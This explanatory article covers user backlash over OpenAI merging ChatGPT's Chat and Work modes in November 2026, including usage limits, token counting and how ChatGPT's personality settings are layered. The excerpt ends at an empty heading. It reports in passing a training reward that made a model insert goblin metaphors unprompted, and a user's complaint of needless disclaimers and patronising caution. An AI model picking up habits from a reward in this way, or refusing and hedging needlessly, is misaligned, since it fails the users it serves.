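# The backlash over lost personality in ChatGPT's merged Chat and Work experience, November 2026

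## What are Chat and Work, and what is OpenAI merging?

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began giving a small group of paying subscribers a version of ChatGPT that merges two modes, Chat for conversation and Work for carrying out tasks. TechRadar's late-November article *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* took its title from one user's complaint. Many other subscribers objected to the usage limits OpenAI had announced with the merger.

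ChatGPT runs on large language models, which are neural networks trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text they receive. They take in and produce text as tokens, short pieces that are often only part of a word, and OpenAI measures a subscriber's usage by counting tokens. Before the user's message, the model also receives instructions from OpenAI, called the system prompt, which the user does not normally see.

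An agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering questions. Software around the model gives it tools, such as a web browser or access to a mailbox. The model chooses a step, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. This repeats until the job is done or a person has to decide something.

ChatGPT has a free version, but the merger mostly concerns three paid plans. Plus is the ordinary subscription, at $20 a month according to eWeek's *OpenAI Courts ‘Vibe Coders’ With New $100 ChatGPT Plan*. Pro is for heavy users and comes in tiers of $100, $200 and, since September 2026, $500 a month. Business is for organisations, which pay by the seat. The people who received the merged version in November were all on Pro, so they pay at least five times as much as Plus subscribers and are probably not typical ChatGPT users.

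### Chat, Work and Codex

Chat is what most people mean by "ChatGPT". The user types a message, reads the reply and types again. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex* lists Chat's uses as asking questions, searching, brainstorming and getting quick conversational help.

Work is an agent, and the user gives it a goal rather than a question. It splits the job into steps, gathers material from files and connected apps, and produces a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck, report or small website. According to OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), Work can work on a complex project for hours. The user can follow its progress, answer its questions, change its direction and approve important actions. Tasks can also repeat on a schedule or start automatically, for example when a new email arrives. On the web and on phones, Work runs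 on remote computers. In the desktop app, it can also use files and programs on the user's computer, with permission.

OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT Work* illustrates the choice between Chat and Work with a team dinner for which someone has to confirm the booking. The restaurant's email is in Gmail, and the latest headcount and dietary restrictions are in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Work collects the details from both and drafts the reply, which the user checks and sends.

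OpenAI does not describe how the same errand would go in Chat. The user would probably look up the headcount, type it in and ask for a polite confirmation, which Chat would write in a few seconds for the user to copy. The user might then ask for a friendlier version, ask whether the restaurant can handle two vegans and a nut allergy, and move on to what to wear. Chat would take no action outside the conversation, and for many purposes it doesn't need to.

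Chat and Work overlap more than the example suggests. Both can use plugins, the add-ons that connect ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, so a Chat user could also have asked ChatGPT to get the headcount from Slack. OpenAI distinguishes the modes by the length of the job and the kind of result. It recommends Chat for a thoughtful answer or a quick edit, and Work for jobs that take several steps and produce a result to review. Because longer tasks take more time and can use more credits, OpenAI advises people to start in Chat "if a conversation is enough".

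By autumn the difference between Chat and Work had narrowed further, because Chat now offered Pro subscribers features very close to what Work was for. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), on 16 October GPT-6 Pro, an option in the Chat tab, became better at using plugins to carry out tasks and gained the ability to run several agents at once on different parts of a task.

The Chat and Work tabs each had their own selection of models, and the two selections only partly overlapped. When Chat moved to GPT-6 on 7 October, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, which Work already offered. OpenAI said the models behind Work and Codex were not changing. By the start of December, Work offered the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, while Chat kept its existing choices. A user who typed the same sentence into both tabs could therefore get replies from two different models,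 and only the model name in a menu would show the difference.

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* defines as a tool for writing, reviewing and shipping code. Work is built on Codex technology. According to the launch post, more than 5 million people were using Codex each week in July, over 1 million of them for work outside software development, which is why OpenAI saw a wider market for it. Codex is not part of the merger. It keeps its own history and its own view in the desktop app, but it will share a usage allowance with the merged ChatGPT.

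### How the tabs came and began to go

The separate tabs lasted less than five months before OpenAI started to remove them. OpenAI had never planned to keep them separate. It had been working openly since March 2026 on a desktop "super" app to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*.

OpenAI launched Work on 9 July 2026. On the web and on phones, it went first to Pro subscribers, large organisations and universities, with Plus and Business to follow within days. In the new desktop app, which also absorbed the separate Codex app, it was available to everyone immediately, including free users. The app's first layout made ordinary Chat hard to find, and OpenAI revised it after complaints. A release note of 16 July from OpenAI (2026) describes the revised layout, which has a switch between ChatGPT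 and Codex and, within ChatGPT, a choice between Chat and Work. Conversations from both modes now appeared in one list.

Two weeks later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that this too was temporary. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI president admits new ChatGPT desktop app is ‘kind of a mess’* reports his interview with the journalist Joanna Stern, in which he accepted that description and said OpenAI had been "hoping to land with zero tabs". He expected that by the end of the year "there should be no Work tab", because its functions would have blended into ChatGPT. The remarks were circulating by 30 July, when InternetUA's *OpenAI змінить ChatGPT після хвилі критики користувачів* (2026) relayed them to Ukrainian readers. People who followed OpenAI closely therefore had about three months' warning before the company wrote to its customers.

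That letter was an email sent around 1 November. *ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner as OpenAI merges Chat and Work* (Sunil, 2026) quotes the email's central promise, that users would be able to "move from exploring an idea to having ChatGPT carry it through" without leaving the place where they started. Using their own files and plugins, they could have ChatGPT make a website or slides, or handle errands online, and they could check and steer the work as it went. Codex would remain separate in the desktop app. The passage covers only tasks and doesn't mention how ChatGPT would talk to people who had no task for it.

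According to the email, OpenAI also planned to test the combined version on a small share of users in the following weeks and then widen access based on their feedback, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布额度新规* (2026) reported on the morning of 2 November, Beijing time.

Early commentators saw the merger as Work moving into Chat rather than as a merger of equals. The Swiss journalist Reto Vogt wrote on 2 November that the agent would soon be the standard way of using ChatGPT, which he saw as the new element. Vogt (2026), in *ChatGPT legt Chat und Work zusammen*, adds that a person who asks for a presentation mid-conversation will be starting an agent's task, perhaps without thinking of it that way. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, an opinion piece published the next day, also describes Work's more autonomous abilities as entering the main conversation. Users used to choose the kind of help they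 wanted by choosing a tab, and the merger passes at least part of that decision to ChatGPT. Neither Vogt nor 凤凰网 reports which model or system prompt will answer ordinary remarks in the merged mode, though a change of personality could depend on either.

The first subscribers got the merged version on Tuesday 24 November. Thibault Sottiaux, a product lead at OpenAI, announced it on X. He wrote that it was going to a limited group of Pro users so that OpenAI could collect feedback before offering it more widely, according to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT ha iniziato a unire Chat e Work, nonostante i feedback*, which translates his post into Italian. He did not say how many people were in the group.

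In the email, OpenAI said only that more people would get the merged mode later, as Vogt noted at the time. The closest it has come to a deadline is Brockman's remark in July about the end of the year. News reports tend to give December as the date of the wider rollout, but they confuse it with a separate change. According to its support pages, OpenAI plans to introduce a single quota in December covering ChatGPT and Codex on the Plus, Pro and Business plans. At the beginning of December, OpenAI was still telling desktop users to pick Chat or Work from a toggle and assuring them that the "fast, familiar Chat experience" was available. Nearly everyone who read about the merger in November therefore still had both tabs in ChatGPT.

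### Why OpenAI wants a single mode

OpenAI told its customers the merger was for convenience, so that a person who has talked an idea through does not have to go elsewhere to have it carried out. This is a fair criticism of the old arrangement, in which someone who planned a trip in Chat and then wanted a spreadsheet of the costs had to know that Work existed, decide that the job was big enough for it, and switch.

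Brockman made a more ambitious case in the interview with Stern, arguing that many people who already rely on AI could be getting far more from it, and that OpenAI wanted agents to reach "mass consumer scale". As evidence, Brockman said the number of Codex users had gone from 5 million to 10 million within days of the July launch. Stern asked whether that was only because OpenAI had pushed Codex into an app people already had. Brockman largely conceded this and replied that bringing such people in was the point. The figure is weak evidence that users wanted an agent, since people can open a redesigned app without having chosen what is in it. It does show what OpenAI hoped to achieve by putting agents in an app people already used. The argument also assumes that people who use ChatGPT just to talk are missing something. Some may be, but others may have only wanted to talk.

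Inside the company, the reasons had more to do with organisation. The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* quotes a memo, first seen by Wired, in which Brockman wrote that OpenAI would invest in "a single agentic platform" and turn ChatGPT and Codex into one agentic experience for everybody. The November merger stops short of that, since Codex stays separate. In an earlier memo, Fidji Simo, another senior executive, complained that "fragmentation has been slowing us down" and making it harder to reach the quality the company wanted. eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push* quotes Simo and connects her remark with the desktop apps. The remark explains why OpenAI dislikes running several products side by side, but she was not writing about the Chat and Work tabs, which did not yet exist.

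Brockman defended releasing the unfinished July design by saying OpenAI has to put things out, get feedback and improve them. OpenAI is taking the same approach in its test on Pro subscribers.

Punto Informatico suspects that OpenAI is merging the modes to ease the load on its data centres and earn more from subscriptions. This inference fits the shared allowance better than the single tab, because OpenAI could have metered Chat and Work together while keeping both tabs. Sunil notes that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic also combined the two kinds of product in September, when it put its chatbot Claude and its task-focused product Cowork under one interface.

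## What did early users say they had lost?

The evidence that anyone lost ChatGPT's personality in the merger is one sentence from one user, which TechRadar put in a headline in late November. Other users whose complaints the press reported that month wrote mostly about usage limits, or about a version of ChatGPT they had not yet received.

### The complaint in TechRadar's headline

TechRadar's headline quotes the complaint "Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone" without identifying the writer, the site where it was posted or the date.

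The quotation shows that the speaker had deliberately tried to shape how ChatGPT talked and felt that its personality was completely gone. It doesn't specify what that personality was. It could have been a named character, a running joke, a blunt manner, or a habit of bringing up things the user had mentioned months earlier. Other people could check some of these losses more easily than others. A screenshot would show that ChatGPT had forgotten the name of the user's dog, but to judge whether it had become less funny, readers would need to see several conversations from before and after the change, and they might still disagree.

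It is also unclear whether the speaker had the merged version. The rest of the headline is about preparing for a December change that "some users are already dreading". Dread suggests that the change had not yet reached those users, but the speaker describes a loss that has already happened. The simplest explanation is that the speaker was one of the Pro subscribers who got the merged version on 24 November, and that other users were dreading it. In that case, the speaker had used it for less than a week.

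The speaker might never have seen the merged version. Chat's tone could have changed when it moved to GPT-6 on 7 October, or the speaker might have tried the Work tab, disliked its tone, and assumed the merged mode would be the same.

The complaint could date back to the summer, when OpenAI replaced its desktop app. A TechRadar writer complained then that projects seemed to have disappeared, leaving conversations about a small-claims case scattered through one long list. Custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, seemed to have vanished too. Someone who kept a favourite character in a custom GPT could have lost it that way, even if the model still wrote as it had before.

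Being a tester is still the most natural reading of "is completely gone", but the headline doesn't establish it.

### Objections from people who were still waiting

The closest thing to a second complaint about personality comes from a Plus subscriber who had long used ChatGPT to write novels. This person offered on OpenAI's developer forum to pay more to keep the existing chat experience, according to 虎嗅网's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026), a Chinese article of 26 November on why the coming update had upset long-standing users. The subscriber would not accept the shared allowance or ChatGPT automatically deciding how to handle each task.

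The novelist's post is evidence of what one user was afraid of losing. 虎嗅网 does not report that the novelist had noticed any change in tone, and they could not have noticed one in the merged version, because OpenAI had given it only to Pro subscribers. The novelist offered to pay more, so price was not the only objection, and a person who writes fiction with ChatGPT probably cares a good deal about its voice.

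The same article describes a person who had subscribed to ChatGPT for more than two years and used it for up to eight hours a day. They had already bought Google's AI subscription and planned to cancel ChatGPT when the new policy reached their account. Their long experience with the old Chat would help them notice a change in its manner, but they had not yet received the new version.

Opinions from the start of November are even less direct evidence of what users had lost. Vogt said in his 2 November commentary that he was not in the test group and still saw both tabs. The next day, a TechRadar headline quoted a user who called the plan the "worst decision ever by OpenAI". That user was reacting to the announced limits, three weeks before the first Pro subscribers received the merged version.

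Some people complained about the layout rather than about ChatGPT's replies. AiSeek's *OpenAI combines Chat and Work limits for a small group* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting, mentions users who said a combined layout could feel more crowded and be harder to navigate. The word "could" suggests that at least some of these users were imagining the new layout.

### Users who liked the idea

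The merger also had defenders, though none in the coverage is known to have been a tester. Peter Yang, who writes about technology, said on X that he was surprised so many people opposed it. According to 虎嗅网, he thought Chat and Work had never needed to be separate. He was discussing how to organise the product and did not comment on whether ChatGPT sounded the same after the merger.

An older post on OpenAI's forum, published by August in a thread titled *ChatGPT App Was a Step in the Wrong Direction*, comes closer to describing what the merged version is meant to do. The user had been working in ordinary chats when a pop-up recommended switching to Work, and the app opened a new Work conversation. There ChatGPT used the browser to log in as the user, diagnosed a problem, fixed it and set up a task to monitor it. The user called this "quite a pleasant surprise".

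This person clearly benefited from being able to move from conversation to action inside one app. However, the post is about a repair and does not mention how ChatGPT talked while doing it. The pop-up also made the switch obvious. A user who sees a new Work conversation open may expect a more businesslike tone there, and may mind it less than if ChatGPT adopted the same tone without warning in the middle of a chat.

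### Similar complaints from before the merger

Well before OpenAI merged Chat and Work, users were complaining that ChatGPT had turned cold. In a forum post titled *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, a user who "used to really like it" blamed a 28 May update to Instant, ChatGPT's quick-reply option. The user found the new tone "incredibly corporate, repetitive, and robotic", and said ChatGPT lost track of the context, put words into their mouth and ignored half of what they asked. The user's biggest complaint was ChatGPT's caution, including needless disclaimers and patronising phrases such as "I understand why you think that way…".

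This complaint is much more useful than the one in TechRadar's headline because it includes the option, the date and a phrase that other users could look for in their own conversations. It is still one person's impression, and it mixes tone with plain mistakes, such as ignoring half the question, which would be annoying in any tone.

The post also makes the November complaint harder to interpret. This user felt an update had ruined ChatGPT when Chat was still separate from anything like the merged mode. OpenAI changes its models often, so in almost any month somebody will be upset about a recent change in tone. Unless the user says which version they were using, a complaint from the week of the merger may have nothing to do with it.

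### How common was the experience?

Nobody outside OpenAI can say what share of testers felt that the personality had gone, because OpenAI has not said how many testers there were. Suppose there were 2,000. After a few days, journalists could have found just one angry post to quote whether 20 testers disliked the new tone or 1,500 did, since most people who are disappointed with a product never write about it.

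Public complaints are a poor sample of what testers experienced. Users who notice no difference have little reason to post, the most strongly worded posts attract replies, and journalists will prefer a headline that says "completely gone" to one that says "a bit flatter than before". The quoted complaint is therefore probably more extreme than the typical tester's experience, though that doesn't mean the speaker was wrong about their own conversations.

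The lack of complaints from other testers is also weak evidence. They had used the merged version for only a few days, and some may have used it only for tasks. They were also all Pro subscribers, who may care more about finished work than about banter, or may have spent more time than most getting ChatGPT to talk the way they like. Either way, their reactions wouldn't reliably predict those of Plus or free users.

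Counting news articles would exaggerate the number of complaints, because several outlets repeated the same reporting. The Swedish site Techkoll's *Open AI testar sammanslagna Chat- och Work-flikar i Chat GPT* (2026) mentions criticism from some subscribers, based on a summary of a TechCrunch article. Four days later, Faisal's *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* (2026) also drew on TechCrunch.

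虎嗅网 counted more than 300 comments under a Reddit post opposing the merger, the largest figure in the coverage. One person can leave several comments, and some may be replies from supporters of the merger. The post was in the community for Codex, whose members had particular reason to worry about their coding allowance.

In an earlier dispute, a petition to restore GPT-4o, a model whose manner many users had loved, gathered almost 21,000 signatures after OpenAI switched it off. TechRadar's *I'm grieving*, which reports the figure, acknowledges that this is small compared with the millions who use ChatGPT every day. There is no comparable count for the merger, and a low one would mean little at this stage, because only a small test group could have lost anything to the merged version in November, whereas everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT lost it.

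A tester could get better evidence without much difficulty by sending the same ten messages to both versions, with the same personal settings, and publishing the replies. ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so it would be best to send each message a few times. No tester appears to have published such a comparison. OpenAI could run a larger one, using ratings of ordinary conversations from testers and from similar Pro subscribers who still have both tabs.

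## How much of the anger was about usage limits?

Usage limits probably accounted for most of the anger. Apart from the sentence about lost personality in TechRadar's headline, the complaints journalists quoted in November were mainly about how much use subscribers would get for their money.

Punto Informatico wrote in a headline on 26 November that OpenAI was starting the merger "despite the feedback". The feedback was criticism of the usage limits, much of which people had posted on social media before the rollout began, though the headline could be misread as saying that testers had tried the new version and rejected it. The article's own concern is that some subscribers will end up with less access to advanced models. It doesn't discuss ChatGPT's tone.

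The article quotes one X user who called the merger "the worst thing you can do right now" and accused OpenAI of "killing" the only feature that made a subscription worth having. Punto Informatico presents the post as a complaint from before the rollout, but Sunil, who gives the English original, describes it as a reply to Sottiaux's announcement, which would date it to 24 November or later. The user doesn't name the feature. They probably meant Chat's separate quota, since Sunil groups the post with complaints about restricted usage, but they might have meant Chat itself.

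According to Faisal, some subscribers had asked OpenAI even earlier, in October, to keep the limits separate so that a long talk with ChatGPT would not use up their allowance for coding. Other critics called the merger a downgrade because they expected less access to advanced reasoning models at the same monthly price. Neither objection depends on how ChatGPT sounds.

### One allowance instead of two

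Under the old system, Work and Codex shared one usage limit and ordinary ChatGPT conversations had another, so chatting did not reduce a subscriber's allowance for agent tasks (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT and Codex to share usage limits starting in December*). Someone who had used up their Codex allowance building an app could still discuss it in Chat with a Thinking model, which reasons for longer before replying. OpenAI measured Chat usage by the number of messages, so a short question used as much of the quota as a request to analyse a long document.

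OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* sets out the rules for the single allowance that Plus, Pro and Business subscribers get from December. OpenAI counts the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. More advanced models and more complex tasks generally use more of the allowance, while Instant uses none. Subscribers can see their remaining allowance and when it resets in their settings. If they run out, they can wait for the reset, upgrade, buy credits for eligible features, or keep using Instant, which an OpenAI spokesperson described as unlimited, according to Sunil.

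The rules don't include the size of the allowance on any plan, and OpenAI still hadn't disclosed it when Keverenge wrote about the change on 25 November. *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* (Collins, 2026) reports that users were asking on 1 December for more transparency about the calculation.

The closest published figures are OpenAI's estimates for the older allowance, which covered only Work and Codex. On Plus, users could send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna, the least demanding model on the list. That is roughly 70 times as many messages with Luna as with Astra. With either model, users could send about nine times as many messages for the lightest tasks as for the heaviest.

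A Plus subscriber can't work out from these estimates how many conversations the new allowance will cover, because OpenAI hasn't said how much it will add for Chat. If it adds nothing, people who use Work or Codex heavily and also talk to advanced models in Chat will lose out. If it adds a generous amount, some people will gain, because a subscriber who never writes code could use the whole allowance for conversation.

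### Why long conversations could use more

A long conversation can use far more tokens than its length suggests, because the model processes the earlier messages again each time it writes a reply.

Suppose each exchange of a message and a reply adds 500 tokens, and the model rereads the whole conversation every time. The first exchange takes 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the fortieth 20,000. The total for 40 exchanges is 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 410,000 tokens, although only 20,000 of them are new. The table shows the same calculation for other lengths. Its last column applies a hypothetical discount, with reread text charged at a tenth of the normal rate.

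| Exchanges | New tokens | Tokens processed | Charge with the assumed discount |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 5,000 | 27,500 | 7,250 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 105,000 | 19,500 |
| 40 | 20,000 | 410,000 | 59,000 |
| 80 | 40,000 | 1,620,000 | 198,000 |

Doubling the length of a long conversation roughly quadruples the number of tokens the model processes. Four separate conversations of ten exchanges each would take 110,000 tokens, about a quarter as many as one conversation of 40. Splitting a conversation would therefore use less of the user's allowance, but the user would lose some of the shared context that may have made the long conversation worth having.

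Codex already has something like this discount. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*, in a version from May, describes separate rates for input, cached input and output. Cached input is text that the system has processed recently and can reuse with less computation. OpenAI's help page on the shared allowance doesn't mention such a discount, so a subscriber can't tell whether the charge for the 40 exchanges would be closer to 410,000 tokens or to 59,000. ChatGPT may also shorten old parts of a conversation before the model rereads them, which would reduce the total further.

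OpenAI warns Codex users that extended sessions use significantly more of their allowance per message because Codex has to hold more context. If the shared allowance works similarly, long conversations with advanced models may use more of it than any other kind of chat. This is an inference from Codex's rules, as OpenAI has not published a comparison of different kinds of conversation.

An agent's task could easily use more of a user's allowance than any chat, even if the user sent only one message. At each step, the model may reread the material for the task, which can include whole files and web pages. In the merged version, a user could start such a task halfway through a conversation and use up allowance they had been saving for talking.

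Users could lose track of their allowance even when Work had its own tab. In *Feature Request*, an August thread on OpenAI's forum, a Plus subscriber described using about 96% of their Work allowance before finding the meter, with the reset still several days away. The subscriber accepted that agents cost money and that plans need limits, but wanted a usage indicator always visible in the main ChatGPT interface. The merger makes this request more reasonable, since people will no longer have to open a separate tab before starting a task that uses a lot of their allowance.

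### Switching to Instant to save allowance

The limits could also change the personality that a user experiences. Someone might write code with Codex all day and like to discuss a novel with a Thinking model in the evening. Their coding didn't count against their Chat quota under the old system, but under the new one it could use up the allowance and leave them with Instant. If Instant's replies are shorter or blander, this person may feel that ChatGPT has lost its personality, although the cause is the quota. Another user might switch to Instant before running out, to save allowance for work.

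The claim that Instant would sound different is an inference, partly because OpenAI has adjusted models separately for different parts of ChatGPT before. In August it gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol with more focused answers, but only in Chat, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*. Work and Codex had their own version of the model. Even two options with the same model name could therefore reply differently.

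But the difference might be small. OpenAI's help for Business customers lists Instant at one end of a scale that runs up to Extra High. If these settings only change how long the same model reasons, a user who moves to Instant might get less careful answers in much the same voice. Some people might prefer the quicker replies.

Switching to Instant could conceivably explain the complaint in TechRadar's headline. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI's help page warned a small group might see the usage changes before December, so the person complaining could have been an early tester on the new allowance. But they would have had to run low within days or start saving their allowance very early. Plus subscribers are more likely than Pro subscribers to be left with Instant. In May, the Pro tiers offered at least five times as much Codex usage as Plus, and OpenAI has since doubled the Work and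 Codex allowance on the $100 and $500 tiers while leaving Plus unchanged.

### OpenAI's forecast

In early November, OpenAI wrote that it expected most users to wait for a reset no more often than they already did. A spokesperson repeated this to TechCrunch for an article published on 25 November, and added that a small fraction of the heaviest users might reach their limits sooner, according to Sunil. The spokesperson also said OpenAI would keep improving efficiency so that subscribers could get more from their plans.

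Keverenge writes that OpenAI expects most users to hit their limits less often than they do today, but OpenAI's own wording would still be accurate if they hit them just as often.

OpenAI's forecast about most users could also be correct even if the people who complained were worse off. If 900 out of 1,000 subscribers never reach a limit, the forecast would hold even if the other 100 had to wait twice as often as before. Those 100 would also be the people most likely to read a help page about limits and post an angry comment. Showing how many people lost out would require usage figures from before and after the change, which OpenAI has but the public does not.

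### The GPT-6.2 correction

In late November, another change reduced how much some subscribers could do. OpenAI had been undercounting use of its GPT-6.2 models and corrected the error. According to Faisal, the same task now used about 40% more of a subscriber's allowance on GPT-6.2 Astra and 25% more on GPT-6.2 Sol. An allowance that had covered 100 similar tasks would now cover about 71 on Astra or 80 on Sol.

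Collins reports that Sottiaux called the earlier calculation a "billing mistake". OpenAI was therefore taking back extra usage it had never meant to give. Subscribers who had planned their work around the usage they had in the first few days with GPT-6.2 still got less than they expected.

The correction was separate from the merger. The Chat tab did not offer the GPT-6.2 models, so people who used only that tab had no reason to notice the correction. But it came within days of the first accounts being merged, so subscribers whose allowance suddenly ran down faster could easily blame the merger.

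Collins attributes the Plus subscribers' complaints of 1 December mainly to this correction. One subscriber wrote on Reddit that they had used a quarter of their five-hour quota in seven minutes, a pace that would use it all in 28 minutes. Without the correction, the quota would have lasted about 39 minutes on Astra, still far short of five hours. The correction made the problem worse, but the model and the size of the task probably mattered more.

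Collins also describes the shared allowance as already in place, and it may have just reached these subscribers. The Reddit post doesn't establish that it had, because Plus had a five-hour limit on Work and Codex long before December. OpenAI brought that limit back in August after several weeks with only a weekly cap, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. Only Pro subscribers were included in the November test of the merged version, so these Plus users were probably angry about their quotas, not about how the merged ChatGPT talked.

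## What gives ChatGPT a personality that a user can shape?

The user in TechRadar's headline had worked hard to craft a personality, and ChatGPT offers several ways to do that. Users can pick a style in the settings, write standing instructions, let ChatGPT remember things about them, or talk to it in a certain way until its replies start to match. All of these build on choices by OpenAI that users can't change. The settings described below are from autumn 2026, when few people had the merged version.

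### What OpenAI decides

A model's basic manner comes from its training. After the model learns to continue text, OpenAI trains it further by rewarding some replies over others, which makes some habits more likely in every conversation. These habits last until OpenAI updates or replaces the model.

Training can also give a model habits by accident. In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins for no apparent reason, for example by calling bugs in code "classic little goblins". *OpenAI's Goblins*, a Substack article from May, summarises the company's explanation. OpenAI had rewarded playful language while training the model for a personality preset called Nerdy, which led the model to produce creature metaphors. Under Nerdy, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% from one model version to the next. Goblins also appeared in responses to people who had never chosen Nerdy, though mentions fell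 by 7% under the Professional preset. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March.

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave. The 29 October version drops much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that style should now depend more on users' preferences. This could eventually make ChatGPT easier to shape, but OpenAI concedes that the models people are using "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

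The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees that OpenAI removed only style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, he points out that the new version of the Spec also plays down principles such as "love humanity" and "be curious", which he considers a mistake. Many users would probably count curiosity as part of ChatGPT's personality. It is unclear whether the new wording has affected any replies yet.

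OpenAI also writes the system prompt, which it can change at any time without releasing a new model. During the goblin episode, it added a line to Codex's instructions telling the model not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were absolutely relevant. Such a line can change how a model talks from one day to the next, and most users would see only the change in its replies.

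### Presets and finer settings

The personality preset, the first layer that users control, has seven options: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The choice lasts until the user changes it or OpenAI withdraws the preset, as it did with Nerdy.

OpenAI's help page on personalities gives sample replies to a person worrying because someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't answered. The Friendly reply begins "Probably. But that's not a moral failing" and continues with reassurance. The Efficient reply begins "You are assuming intent from silence."

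A preset guides how ChatGPT talks to the user, but when ChatGPT writes an email, a résumé, a social media post or code, it should follow the request and the context instead. In OpenAI's example, a user with the Friendly preset asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs and gets ordinary, functional code.

The preset can still affect the sentence that introduces the code. For a simple maze game request, the Cynical sample begins by describing a game "so simple it makes Pac-Man look like an epic RPG", while the Efficient sample has no introduction. Someone who mainly asks ChatGPT to produce things will therefore see less of their preset than someone who mainly talks to it.

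Four finer settings adjust warmth, enthusiasm, the use of headers and lists, and emojis. Users can set each one to More, Default or Less, and the choice carries over into new chats. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows how they change the answer to a request for job interview tips. With more warmth, the answer starts with "You've got this", and with less it goes straight to company research. The less warm answer should be just as long and complete. A reviewer who tried these settings in December 2025, when they were new, found they worked instantly, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*.

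### Custom instructions and memory

Users write custom instructions in their own words, and the instructions stay in place until the user edits them. Free users can write up to 1,500 characters. Plus, Pro and Business subscribers had the same limit until July, when OpenAI raised theirs to 5,000. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, changes apply immediately to all chats, including existing ones, but a later answer on the same page limits them to future conversations. Opening a new chat is therefore probably the more reliable way to test a new instruction.

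OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends custom instructions for stable preferences, such as tone, and memory for recurring context, such as the user's job or current projects. Memory is harder for users to control because ChatGPT writes much of it. Some of it is saved memories, which are separate details that ChatGPT saved on its own or at the user's request. They remain until someone deletes them.

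The rest comes from past chats. A background process that OpenAI calls dreaming goes through many conversations and keeps a summary up to date, so a planned trip to Singapore is later listed as a past one. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which introduced the current version in June 2026, compares the original 2024 system to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The current version can also save details that the user never asked ChatGPT to remember.

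OpenAI judges memory by whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays up to date. A running joke could count as useful context, but OpenAI's examples are about camera equipment, vegetarian meals and travel, so they show little about how well memory preserves a sense of humour.

### Projects, custom GPTs and the conversation itself

A project is a group of chats that share files and instructions. A custom GPT also has its own instructions, including for tone, but OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* explains that it doesn't use saved memory, the user's custom instructions or previous conversations. A character built in a custom GPT therefore starts afresh in each conversation.

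OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs and wants their makers to move to plugins. People with personal accounts can no longer create custom GPTs, although existing ones still work for now. For many large organisations, the retirement date is 11 December 2026. Some users may therefore lose a carefully written character this winter for reasons unrelated to Chat and Work.

The last layer is the current conversation, which the user and ChatGPT write together. A language model continues the text it receives, so a long run of playful messages makes another playful reply more likely. A conversation can develop a style this way without the user asking for it. A new chat starts without the earlier messages, except for what memory carries over.

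Instructions at the start of a chat may also stop working as it goes on. *OpenAI’s Goblins* reports that 20 or 30 exchanges after a request such as "be concise", the replies drift back towards the user's settings. This is the author's experience, and the article gives no measurements.

### How the layers reach the model

Apart from training, everything that shapes ChatGPT's personality reaches the model as text. When the user sends a message, the software behind ChatGPT puts together a document containing the system prompt, wording for the preset and finer settings, the custom instructions, some memories and the conversation so far. The model then continues that document.

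OpenAI doesn't show users the finished document, so this description is partly an inference. Its advice to developers supports the inference. OpenAI tells those who want the effect of custom instructions in their own apps to use a system message, which is text placed before the conversation. A new preset also takes effect in existing conversations, and OpenAI is unlikely to retrain a model each time a user changes a setting. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that the finer settings probably work as an extension of custom instructions.

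Memory involves an extra step, because the software has to select what to include. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for earlier context only when it is likely to improve a response. A detail can therefore be in the user's memory summary but missing from the text the model uses to write a particular reply.

When instructions conflict, the model should follow what OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI's firm rules come first, followed by instructions from developers and then from users. Many of OpenAI's other guidelines are defaults that users can override. For example, a user's request to be roasted should generally outweigh the default against abuse. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy essentially unchanged in the October version.

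OpenAI is less exact about what happens when a user's own settings conflict. Presets, custom instructions and memories are supposed to work together. A saved memory that the user prefers serious replies may weaken or override a playful preset, and so may a request in the current chat. The new Model Spec also has a section on using memories and past chats as evidence of what a person wants. Mowshowitz summarises it as saying that the model should adapt to this context without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. For example, it shouldn't add a pun to a eulogy just because the user usually likes puns.

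### One user's ChatGPT, layer by layer

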